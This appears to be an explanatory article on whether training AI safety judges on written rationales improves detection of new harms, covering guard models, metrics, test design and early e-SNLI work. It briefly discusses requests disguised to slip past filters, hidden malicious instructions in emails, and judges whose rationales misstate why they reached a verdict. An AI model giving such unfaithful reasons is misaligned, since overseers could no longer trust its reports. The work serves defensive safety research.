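# Does training safety judges on written rationales help them detect new kinds of harm?

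## Safety judges, labels and written rationales

A safety judge is a model that decides whether a piece of text, or an action by an AI system, is harmful. Most recent safety judges are language models. Some grade the behaviour of other models during research and training. Others, called guard models, screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers.

Developers can train a safety judge on verdicts alone (label-only training) or on verdicts with written reasons, called rationales. Rationales cost more to produce, and a judge that also writes them in use costs more to run. Researchers disagree about what benefits rationales bring, especially for kinds of harm that were not in the training examples.

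### What a judge takes in and puts out

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and much-copied guard model from Meta. The 7-billion-parameter language model is given a list of harm categories with a description of what is forbidden under each, an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the code of the category, but no reasons for its answer.

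The user and the chatbot need separate verdicts because a safe question can get an unsafe answer. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning. Many later judges give a third verdict, on whether the chatbot refused.

A safety judge trained on written rationales can output a rationale as well as labels. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, the documentation of a small guard model, gives an example in which a user asks how to shoplift without getting caught. The chatbot declines and adds that shoplifting is illegal and unethical. A label-only judge that classifies this exchange correctly returns two lines, one labeling the request harmful and the other labeling the reply unharmful. NVIDIA's model writes a short rationale before the same two lines. According to the rationale,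 the request falls under "Illegal Activity" because it seeks guidance on theft, and the reply is unharmful because it is a refusal and "provides an ethical alternative".

The reply provides no alternative. Both verdicts are correct, and part of the reason for one of them is false.

### How a judge learns

The standard method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text, show it example inputs paired with desired outputs, and adjust its weights to make those outputs more probable. The desired output is the verdict alone in label-only training, and usually a rationale followed by the verdict in rationale training. Everything else can stay the same. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes two training runs that share a base model, data and schedule and differ only in the text the model has to produce.

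People often supply the verdicts. Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for unsafe behaviour) labelled the 13,997 examples behind Llama Guard. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, surveyed existing training sets for guard models and found mostly human classifications without the reasoning behind them. To add reasoning, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a teacher model, a stronger model that writes training material for a smaller one. They gave it each request, the chatbot's reply and the correct labels, and asked it to write the steps leading to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 written steps. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, used DeepSeek-R1 in the same way. *ThinkGuard* (2025) uses a stronger model's critiques, which are explanations that justify a classification. The judge in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning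 Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) instead learns from reasoning that it generated itself.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 saw the correct label before writing their rationales, so each rationale is an argument for a conclusion already given. It may still contain the true reason for the label, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

Chain-of-thought reasoning means writing out steps before giving an answer. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so a rationale can influence a verdict only if it comes first.

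### Rationales in training, rationales in use, and policies

A policy is the set of written rules that define what a safety judge should count as harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from what the items labelled unsafe have in common. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead receive a policy with each item, so a developer can rewrite the rules without retraining the model. The same text can then get a different verdict under a different policy. In an example from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a user asks which dietary supplements might lower cholesterol. The request is unsafe under the model's default policy but safe under a custom policy that permits general advice on health and diet.

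A safety judge can be trained on rationales, write a rationale when it judges, or be given a policy to read, and each of these can be done without the others. Policies and rationales are often combined, though, and people tend to call the whole combination "reasoning".

| Judge | Trained on rationales | Writes a rationale in use | Receives a policy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, from Na | no | no | no |
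| Llama Guard, from Inan and colleagues | no | no | yes |
| A general chatbot told to think step by step | not as a judge | yes | if the user adds one |
| GuardReasoner, from Liu and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Nemotron 4B from NVIDIA, reasoning off | yes | no | yes |
| Nemotron 4B from NVIDIA, reasoning on | yes | yes | yes |

Llama Guard shows that a judge can learn to follow a policy from labels alone. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the list of rules and changed the label to "safe". Because the same conversation now had a different correct label, the model had to use the rules it was given.

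*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) aims for the opposite, a judge that is trained on rationales but doesn't write them in use. The model first learns to write rationales, and later training compresses them into internal steps that produce no text. A developer would want this if the benefit of rationales comes from what the model learns in training, because the judge can then answer without the delay of writing them out.

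OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner is harder to place in the table. It reads a policy and writes out its reasoning, but OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts, rather than by having it imitate a teacher's rationales.

These distinctions affect what a comparison can show. If GuardReasoner beats Llama Guard on a test, the cause could be the rationales in its training data, the rationales it writes before answering, or its newer base model and nearly ten times as many training examples.

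### Counting hits and false alarms

As an invented example, suppose a judge screens 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. A confusion table groups the messages by whether each message is actually harmful, in the rows, and by the judge's verdict, in the columns.

| | Judge flags it | Judge lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the judge flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 80 of 125, or 0.64. The score that most papers on guard models report is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

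$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a judge cannot have a high F1 through recall alone. This is useful because a judge can get perfect recall by flagging everything.

F1 has two weaknesses that matter here. First, it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless messages in the test set. If the same judge were tested on 500 of each, with recall still at 0.80 and a false positive rate of 5%, its F1 would rise to 0.86 even though the judge was no better. Second, F1 can obscure a judge's failure to detect a new kind of harm. If ten of the 100 harmful messages belonged to a category absent from training, and all ten were among the 20 the judge missed, its recall on that category would be zero, but the overall scores would not show this.

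Many judges also produce a score that determines the verdict. In Llama Guard, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its answer. The operator sets a threshold, and the judge flags any item that scores above it. Lowering the threshold increases both recall (the share of harmful items caught) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged). Google's machine-learning course recommends prioritizing recall when a miss is worse than a false alarm. This generally applies to serious harms, but message volume limits how many false positives a service can tolerate. At a false positive rate of 5%, a service with a million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. Na therefore argues that live systems should fix a small false positive rate and measure recall at that rate.

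### Why new harms are the hard case

A label-only judge needs labelled examples, and no one can label a harm until someone has noticed it. OpenAI describes the traditional method as curating thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand and retraining whenever the policy changes. People can misuse AI systems in new ways before this work is done.

AI systems also change. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sorted 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, written between January 2025 and June 2026, into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The complaints that changed over those 18 months included privacy and security breaches by AI agents, and grief after a company discontinued an AI companion. Reddit posts are noisy evidence, and no judge could prevent that grief by screening messages one at a time. But safety judges are meant to stop agents from leaking private files,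 and a judge trained only on chatbot conversations may never have seen an example of such a leak.

A policy change can also turn an old message into a new violation. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a collection of 50,000 posts in which a change of policy alters the correct label for 10,000. A judge that reads its policy has an advantage in such cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) points out that the operator can give it the updated text, while a supervised classifier may need new labels and more training. But policies rest on lists of known harms, and *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content under custom policies, notes that such lists are hard to keep up to date. Until a rule covers a new harm, the judge has only what it learned in training. A new harm can therefore mean a new topic, a new rule or just a new source of text, and some of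 these are harder to handle than others.

### Two rival answers

One answer is that rationales teach the rule behind the labels. A label carries little information, so many rules can fit the same set of labels. Take a judge whose training examples of theft are all requests about shops, wallets and cars. It could learn that helping someone take another person's property is harmful, or only that the word "steal" is a bad sign, and score equally well on the training data. Suppose a user then tells an AI agent to copy a colleague's private address book to an outside server. The wording doesn't resemble shoplifting, but training on rationales such as "this seeks help in taking what belongs to someone else" would at least have exposed the judge to the idea that connects the two cases.

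Liu and colleagues argue that guard models struggle with new types of harm because they depend on categories that people designed by hand, and that intermediate reasoning lets a judge recognise categories outside any fixed list. Sreedhar and colleagues likewise began with the hypothesis that a guard model taught to reason about harm, and given a list of harm categories, would outperform a plain classifier. OpenAI holds that reasoning helps its models generalise to newly written policies. This claim is related but different, because it concerns reasoning while the model is in use and has the rules available.

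The opposing view is that rationale training mostly teaches a judge to write convincing text around a verdict it would have reached anyway. Na argues this most directly. Deciding whether a message is harmful is a short labelling task, unlike the long mathematical problems on which chain-of-thought has been shown to help, and a rationale derived from the message adds no information to it. Na concedes that writing out steps could still make the decision easier to compute. But if the judge has in effect decided by the time it finishes reading, the rationale only defends the decision. A judge that mistook the address-book request for routine office work would then write a fluent paragraph about the usefulness of backups. The way teachers write rationales gives this worry some support, since a student that imitates arguments for known conclusions may learn little more than how such arguments sound.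 *ConsisGuard* (2026), which studies whether a guard's reasoning matches its decisions, similarly cites earlier research to warn that rationales can be inconsistent, composed after the fact, or only weakly tied to the decision.

If training on rationales teaches a judge the rule, that judge should detect more new harms than an otherwise identical label-only judge at the same false positive rate, and its advantage should be larger on new harms than on familiar ones. If the training teaches only justification, the two judges should perform about equally on both, and the rationales for wrong verdicts should read as well as the rationales for right ones. A mixed result is also possible, in which training on rationales helps a judge catch more harm, but the rationales it writes in use still misreport what its verdicts depended on.

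## Setting up a fair test on new harms

Testing whether rationales help with new harms requires new test items and judges whose training differs only in the rationales. From least to most novel, the items can involve a new dataset, a new style of request, a new policy, a harm category that the developers withheld from training, or a new setting, such as the actions of an AI agent instead of chat messages. This order is rough, since an agent can do a familiar kind of harm in an unfamiliar setting. Only a new policy or a withheld category guarantees that a harm is new in the strict sense, meaning that its rule or category was absent from the training data.

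### New datasets, familiar harms

Much of the research uses the same seven datasets. Sreedhar and colleagues tested on all seven and trained on WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0.

| Dataset | What it contains | What is new for a judge trained on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Requests and chatbot replies on a broad range of harms, including finance and entertainment | Nothing |
| Aegis 2.0 | Requests and replies, with more weight on social and political content | The source, and some of the categories |
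| ToxicChat | Messages from real conversations between users and chatbots | The source |
| OpenAI Moderation | Texts labelled for undesired content | The source and the list of categories |
| XSTest | Harmless requests with alarming words, such as "how to kill a Python process?" | The style |
| DynaGuardrail | Requests to judge under stated policies, including bans on financial and tax advice | The policy |
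| CoSA | Requests in special contexts, such as games that allow slurs | The policy, which may contradict the training labels |

WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 both cover cybersecurity, hate speech and misinformation, so a judge trained on one has already been trained on many of the harms in the other. Some prompts also nearly match. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, measured the overlap in content words between test and training prompts. For 10.2% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts, some WildGuardMix training prompt had an overlap of at least 90%. The figure was 0.0% for WildGuardMix test prompts compared with Aegis 2.0 training prompts.

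A test can use new category names without testing new harms. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model whose training data had one category for crime, while its test data splits crime into property crime, cybercrime and drug crimes. This stops the model from scoring well by memorising category labels, but the underlying harms are much the same.

Whether a dataset counts as new also depends on what the judge was trained on. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji et al., 2025) trained a reasoning guard model partly on OpenAI Moderation and used WildGuardMix's test set to represent "emerging" harm categories. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) did the reverse, training on WildGuardMix and treating OpenAI Moderation as unseen. In *RSafe*'s motivating example, a user asks how to download Netflix shows without paying. This harm would be new to a guard with no training on copyright, which may let the request through.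 Testing on a dataset with a different list of categories gives weaker evidence that a judge can detect new harms, because many of its items may still involve familiar ones such as violence or fraud.

Even so, a change of dataset alone can lower scores a lot. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained separate versions of a guard model, each on a single dataset. The version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 of 0.84 on ToxicChat's test items, compared with 0.69 for the version trained on WildGuardMix. They also point out that GuardReasoner's training data drew on Aegis, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, so its scores on those three don't measure how well it performs on data from a new source.

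Part of the drop on unfamiliar datasets comes from shortcuts in the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to detect attacks and harmful requests from 18 datasets. Their AUC, the probability that a random malicious item scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.997 on new items from the training datasets and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Another classifier could identify which dataset an item came from 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising that an item came from one of them was enough to label it correctly.

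An unfamiliar style of request can also lower a judge's score. WildGuardMix's test set contains plain requests and others disguised to get past a filter. When Zheng and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on it, F1 was 0.87 on the plain requests and 0.61 on the disguised ones.

### New policies and withheld categories

A policy test changes the rule, as DynaGuardrail does with its ban on tax advice. This kind of test measures how well a judge applies a rule it is given, but not whether the judge would catch a harm that no rule mentions.

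To measure how well a judge detects new kinds of harm, researchers have to remove a whole category of harm from the training data and then test on it. Few published studies seem to do this with guard models. Islam and Surdeanu did it with LEG, a small classifier that also marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. They chose four WildGuardMix topics at random, deleted all the training items on those topics, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the full dataset.

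| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Disinformation | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Violence and physical harm | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns general signs of unsafe behaviour. That may be true, but three of the removed topics were probably similar to topics still in the training data. For example, the experiment removed the disinformation topic but kept WildGuardMix's separate category for material harm caused by misinformation. Copyright has no similar category, and a request for the full text of a novel looks much like any other request for text. The experiment also lacked a label-only model trained on the same reduced data, so it can't show whether marking the words helped.

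Fomin found that related data had a similar effect. Two of the 18 datasets consisted of direct harmful requests. When the classifiers trained on one, they caught 71.1% of the requests in the other. When both were left out of training, they caught 44.6%. A single related dataset can therefore make a difference of 26.5 percentage points, though Fomin's categories are types of attack, not topics of harm.

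Claims about "unseen" categories therefore need checking. *R²-Guard* (2024) reports good results on unseen safety categories, but it adds a detector built for each new category. This is a useful way to extend a guard, though it doesn't test whether the guard can detect a kind of harm withheld from its training.

Withholding a category properly takes some work because many items belong to more than one. A request for malware that steals bank details is both a cyberattack and a fraud. If its only label is "cyberattack", it will stay in the training data when the researchers remove fraud. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a procedure that avoids this. A language model labels each training example with every category that applies. The researchers then remove every example with the withheld label and check the rest by hand. They also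 remove test items that belong to the training category.

### New settings

*BELLS* (2024) proposed separate tests of safeguards for established failures, emerging failures and new kinds of AI system. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed scheme, in which an input can be unseen because of its general format (an agent's log, for a judge trained on chat), its exact layout, its policy, a new combination of familiar features, or its content. Only the last category covers new domains and mechanisms of harm.

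Pham and colleagues ran experiments on new layouts and new policies. They began with the 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model for chat. Its F1 was 0.85 on WildGuardMix's test prompts but only 0.10 on ATBench, a collection of long logs in which agents use tools. They then had a language model rewrite 1,000 labelled cases as conversations, single-agent logs and multi-agent logs. For example, an attempt to leak private data could appear as a request in one version and as a tool call in another.

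Ordinary training on the labels of these rewritten cases raised F1 on ATBench to 0.47. Pham and colleagues raised it to 0.66 by adding two training objectives, one that pulls the model's internal representations of the same case closer together and one that penalises misplaced confidence. None of this used rationales, so before crediting rationales with a gain on agent logs, researchers should give the label-only judge training examples in the same formats. Pham and colleagues make no claim about entirely new domains of harm.

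A judge that performs almost as well in one new setting may perform much worse in another. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduced PolicyGuard, which checks web agents' actions against a written policy. When the researchers trained it on four web domains and tested it on a fifth, average F1 fell only from about 0.93 to 0.91. But when Pham and colleagues ran PolicyGuard on ATBench, F1 was 0.07. ATBench requires a general safety verdict rather than a policy check, so both the task and the logs changed.

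### Which judges to compare

The next step after finding suitable test items is to train the judges. They should share a base model, training items and labels. A full comparison includes six versions of the judge.

| Arm | Output in training | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | Verdict | The baseline |
| Label-only, equal compute | Verdict, with more passes or more examples | Whether extra computation explains the gain |
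| Rationale before the label | Rationale, then verdict | The total effect of training on rationales and writing them |
| Rationale after the label | Verdict, then rationale | Whether the gain survives when the rationale can't influence the verdict |
| Shuffled rationale | Another item's rationale, then verdict | Whether the rationale has to fit the item |
| Rationale-trained, run without writing | Rationale and verdict | Whether the gain survives when the judge writes only the verdict |

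The equal-compute arm matters because rationales are long. In Sreedhar and colleagues' main experiment, rationales averaged 300 tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), while a verdict takes only a few. The researchers trained all their models for the same number of passes through the data, so the number of examples was equal, but the rationale-trained judge had far more text to learn from. With the same computation, a label-only judge could be trained on more labelled items or built on a larger base model.

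For the shuffled arm, researchers swap rationales between items that have the same verdict. The rationales keep their length, vocabulary and tone but no longer explain the items they're paired with. If a judge trained this way does as well as one trained on the correct rationales, the gain didn't come from the reasons themselves.

For the arm that runs without writing, the method used by Sreedhar and colleagues gives the cleaner comparison. They trained a single model with rationales on a random half of the items and without them on the other half, using a marker to indicate which output they wanted. With the marker set to "no reasoning", the model does the same amount of computation as a label-only judge, whereas the internal steps in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* still add some.

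### Other explanations for a gain

Even with all six arms, a gain might come from something other than learning to reason about harm, such as the teacher's knowledge. Sreedhar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on rationales from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Rationales from such a model can contain facts that the judge lacked, such as what a chemical is used for or how a particular scam works. The label-only judge never gets those facts. Researchers can check for this by using rationales that the small model wrote itself.

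A fair test also has to account for what the base model learned before its training as a judge. Withholding copyright examples from the fine-tuning data doesn't remove the topic from the text on which the base model first trained. On CoSA, Sreedhar and colleagues' base model had an F1 of 0.822 with no training as a judge and 0.818 after label-only training on WildGuardMix, so nearly all of that ability was there at the start. If rationale training then produces a higher score than label-only training on a new harm, it may have taught the judge something, or it may only have preserved more of what the base model could already do. The results should therefore include the base model's score before any training as a judge.

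Prior knowledge can also make a judge less accurate. *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, tested more than 20 language models and found that they struggled when new rules contradicted the judgments they had learned earlier. Such rules make a useful test because a judge can't pass by repeating those judgments.

Wrong labels in the training data can also favour one arm. Teachers have trouble writing a good argument for a wrong label, so if researchers throw out items with poor rationales, they also throw out some mislabelled items. The rationale-trained judge then gets cleaner data than the label-only judge, unless both train on the same filtered set, as they should. Islam and Surdeanu kept every item, and when an explanation failed their check, they trained on the label alone.

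### Equal false positives

In one of Fomin's experiments, changing a judge's prompt but not its weights raised both recall and false alarms. The judge, an ordinary language model, looked for malicious instructions hidden in emails and other material. With a plain prompt, it caught 11.0% of them and flagged 1.4% of harmless items. With a prompt that cast it as a security analyst, it caught 93.0% and flagged 18.9% of harmless items. Recall alone would make the second prompt look like a huge improvement.

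*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard whose harmless training examples were all safe requests containing harm-related words. The guard gave scores near 1 to between 7% and 11% of ordinary chat prompts. To limit these false alarms, the researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.9995, and recall fell to 0.40. Adding ordinary prompts to the training data fixed the problem.

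Before comparing recall, researchers need to set each judge's threshold so that all the judges have the same false positive rate on the same harmless messages. These messages should resemble real traffic and include some that are similar to the withheld category but harmless. For copyright, these might be requests to summarise a novel or quote a line from it. The set also needs to be large. At a target rate of 1%, 1,000 harmless messages yield about ten false alarms, and chance alone can easily change that number by three.

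### How many test items

Suppose that researchers withhold one category and collect 400 harmful items from it. At the same false positive rate, the label-only judge catches 320 of them (80%) and the rationale-trained judge catches 336 (84%). If each judge had its own separate sample of 400, the gap divided by its standard error, the typical size of chance variation, would be:

$$\frac{0.84 - 0.80}{\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{400} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{400}}} \approx 1.5$$

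Two equally good judges would show a gap at least this large by chance about 14% of the time, so the result is weak evidence. But both judges assessed the same 400 items, so researchers can compare their verdicts item by item.

| | Label-only judge catches it | Label-only judge misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale-trained judge catches it | 306 | 30 |
| Rationale-trained judge misses it | 14 | 50 |

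The judges agree on 356 items, which say nothing about which is better. If the two were equally good, the other 44 would split like coin tosses. They split 30 to 14, and McNemar's test compares that difference with what chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{30 - 14}{\sqrt{30 + 14}} \approx 2.4$$

Chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. The recall figures haven't changed, but the paired analysis makes the evidence much stronger. Readers can't do this calculation if a paper reports only 80% and 84%. The 44 disagreements are also the best place to look for label errors, and people can recheck them without knowing which judge gave which verdict.

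With 100 items and the same proportions, z would be only 1.2. Even with more items, two training runs of the same method can produce different judges, which is why Islam and colleagues averaged their scores over three runs. And 400 copyright requests still cover only one new category. Islam and Surdeanu's results varied so much between topics that a study of copyright or violence alone would have been misleading.

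Showing that rationales help more with new harms than with familiar ones takes still more data. Suppose the rationale-trained judge gains four percentage points on the withheld category and one point on 400 items from familiar categories, with 44 disagreements in each set. The four-point gain is fairly convincing on its own, but the three-point difference between the gains is only about 1.3 standard errors.

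## Why explanations might help, and the first tests in language inference

Researchers argued for rationale training and began testing it several years before guard models existed. They usually called rationales "explanations" and worked mostly on a task called natural language inference.

### From ambiguous labels to a named feature

Suppose a developer trains a judge on 200 messages. The 100 harmful ones all mention a weapon and ask for help injuring someone. The 100 harmless ones do neither. At least four rules fit these labels perfectly, but they give different verdicts on two new messages, one asking who invented the crossbow and the other asking how to make a neighbour's brakes fail.

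| Rule the judge might learn | Training messages | Crossbow question (harmless) | Brakes question (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag any mention of a weapon | All correct | Wrongly flags it | Misses it |
| Flag any request for help in injuring someone | All correct | Correct | Correct |
| Flag a message if either is true | All correct | Wrongly flags it | Correct |
| Flag a message only if both are true | All correct | Correct | Misses it |

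More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because all four rules would still have a perfect score after 20,000 such messages. The judge would then learn whichever rule is easiest to learn, and weapon words are easy to spot.

Now suppose that each harmful message comes with a rationale, such as "asks how to injure a flatmate with a kitchen knife". The argument for rationale training is that the rationale states the feature that matters, so the judge has to detect that feature to write the rationale, and will then use it to reach its verdict. If all of this holds, the judge catches the question about the brakes even though no training message involved sabotage.

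This may not hold. If every harmful message came with the same sentence, such as "this seeks help in injuring someone", the judge could learn to write that sentence whenever it found a word for a weapon. Even if the rationales were specific, the judge could detect the intent to injure, write about it, and still base its verdict on the weapon word.

The developer could also label the two new messages and add them to the training data, which takes less work than writing rationales. The crossbow question eliminates the first and third rules in the table, and the brakes question eliminates the fourth. Two labels can then replace 100 rationales, but only if the developer already suspects that the judge is relying on weapon words.

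### How many examples a rationale can save

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, worked out how many examples a learner needs when it sees the steps to each answer as well as the answer. (CoT stands for chain of thought.)

With labels alone, a rule that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of items has a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ of fitting any one training example, and $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ of fitting $m$ of them. Eliminating all such rules takes a number of examples that grows as $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ measures how large the set of candidate rules is. With steps as well, a wrong rule has to match both the answers and the steps. The measure that Altabaa and colleagues introduce compares a candidate rule $h$ with the correct rule $h_\star$:

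$$I(h_\star, h) = -\log \Pr[\,h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same steps and the same answer}\,]$$

The CoT information is the lowest value of $I$ among all rules that give wrong answers more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. This value belongs to the wrong rule that is hardest to catch. With $I$ set to this value, the number of examples needed grows as $d/I$ instead of $d/\varepsilon$.

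As an invented example, take 1,000 candidate rules and a learner that should have a 95% chance of eliminating every rule with an error rate above 1%. With labels alone, it needs about

$$\frac{\ln(1000/0.05)}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 985$$

examples. If each wrong rule matches the correct steps and answer on at most 70% of items, the denominator becomes $-\ln 0.70$, and 28 examples are enough. If the steps differ only where the answers differ, as with the stock sentence about injuring someone, $I$ is roughly equal to $\varepsilon$ and the steps save nothing.

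Altabaa and colleagues also ran simulations with two artificial families of functions, and the number of examples needed closely matched the theory. Applying the result to safety judges is harder. In the theory, the steps record how the correct rule reaches its answer, while a teacher model's rationale argues for a label it has already seen. The main result also concerns error on items drawn the same way as the training data, though an appendix discusses transfer to other data. On messages like the 200 in the weapons example, the weapon rule makes no errors, so it isn't a wrong rule under the theorem. The theory therefore gives better support to the claim that rationales reduce the number of examples needed than to the claim that they help with new harms.

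### Choosing between features that always agree

An experiment with simulated agents comes closer to the weapons problem. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for picking the odd one out among several objects in a virtual room. In one experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

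Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by colour, the easiest of the three features. The researchers trained other agents to also predict short explanations that mentioned only one feature. These agents chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time. The rewards were the same in every case, so the explanations caused the difference.

The agents produced explanations and actions through separate outputs and didn't need the explanations in the test, so the benefit came from what they learned in training. A developer would want the same from a judge that learns from rationales but writes only verdicts. The content of the explanations also mattered, since explanations drawn at random from other rooms brought no benefit in a related test. Giving agents the explanations to read, instead of training them to predict the explanations, didn't help either.

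This is good evidence that explanations can determine which of several equally successful features a model uses. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because a program wrote every explanation and the objects varied in only a few ways. The agents also followed whichever feature the explanations named (colour, shape or texture), so a teacher model that consistently named the wrong feature might steer a judge just as effectively.

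### What the model may already know

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three roles for explanations. As targets, they are what the model learns to produce, as in rationale training. As inputs, they are what the model reads, for example when it retrieves explanations of similar past cases. As priors, they restrict what the model learns, for example when researchers penalise it for relying on words that people marked as irrelevant. They cite four earlier studies that used written explanations as targets, and accuracy on the task did not improve in any of them. They call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without that affecting how it does the task.

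The study mainly tested explanations as inputs, using an artificial task. The model saw a sequence of 20 numbers and had to decide whether one number occurred more often than another. A code at the start determined which two numbers to count, and the explanation named them along with two others. With 5,000 training sequences and no explanations, accuracy was about 62%. When the model could retrieve explanations from earlier sequences, accuracy exceeded 98%. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations raised accuracy to only 87%.

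Explanations failed, however, when the training data contained a second pair of numbers whose counts always pointed to the same answer as the relevant pair. This is the weapons problem again. Accuracy was around 75%, which is what a model would score if it answered "yes" whenever either pair pointed to that answer. The explanations probably failed because the model read them instead of learning to write them, and because they were strings of numbers whose meaning it had to work out. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations can help a model choose between two equally predictive features only if it can already interpret the explanations. A modern language model given rationales in plain English has an advantage here.

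Hase and Bansal list six conditions for explanations to help. Three concern the retrieval system, and the other three also apply to rationale training. The explanation has to give the model something it can't easily infer from the input alone, it has to be relevant to other items, and the model has to be able to interpret it.

The main objection to the whole argument concerns the first condition, since a pretrained model may already know what an explanation would tell it. Hase and Bansal tested retrieval on three real datasets and found no statistically significant improvement on any of them. On the largest, with 549,367 training examples, accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them, a difference well within the margin of error. On another, doubling the ordinary training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

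The objection is serious for safety judges, as the CoSA scores of Sreedhar and colleagues' base model showed. But a model can detect a feature without using it in its verdict. Any recent language model can tell a question about crossbow history from a plan to hurt someone. Label-only training on the 200 messages may still teach it to rely on weapon words, because no label in the data penalises this. A rationale could then help by directing the model to a feature it can already detect. It helps less when the labels already show which feature matters.

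### Natural language inference and e-SNLI

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise that a man leans over a pickup truck implies the hypothesis that he is touching a truck, so the label is entailment.

The task suited research on rationales because its best-known dataset, SNLI, has shortcuts much like the weapon words. Hypotheses containing "nobody" or "sleeping" usually contradict their premises. A model given only the hypothesis, and so unable to compare it with the premise, still gets 67% of the labels right.

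Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, paid more than 6,000 crowd workers to write explanations for the roughly 570,000 pairs in SNLI. For the truck example, the worker wrote that leaning over the truck implies touching it. The researchers then trained a model to explain labels from the hypothesis alone. In a sample of 100 pairs, a hypothesis-only model got 66 labels right, but the generated explanations scored the equivalent of only about seven correct ones. This supports the step of the argument that says a model can't easily write the right rationale from a shortcut that gives it the right label.

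The next step, from writing the rationale to a better verdict, did not follow.

| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Correct explanations in a hand-checked sample |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | None written |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0% | 35% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.7% | 64% |

In the last version, one model wrote the explanation and another predicted the label from that explanation alone. The explanations were much better, but the labels were less accurate. Accuracy depended on how well the first model wrote, since a classifier given the crowd workers' explanations predicted 96.8% of the labels correctly. This result also shows how strongly an explanation can reveal the label it was written to support.

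Camburu and colleagues then tested the version that gives the label first on two other inference datasets, without further training. On SICK-E, average accuracy over five runs was 53.3% with label-only training and 53.5% with explanations. On MultiNLI, which covers several genres of speech and writing, it was 57.0% with label-only training and 57.2% with explanations. These differences are smaller than the typical variation between runs. When the model labeled a MultiNLI example correctly, its explanation was correct only 2% of the time.

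The researchers also reused the models' internal representations of sentences for ten other tasks. The representations from the explanation-trained model did significantly better on four tasks and significantly worse on one. Training on explanations changed what the model learned, but it made almost no difference to inference on new data.

### Fluent explanations, worse labels

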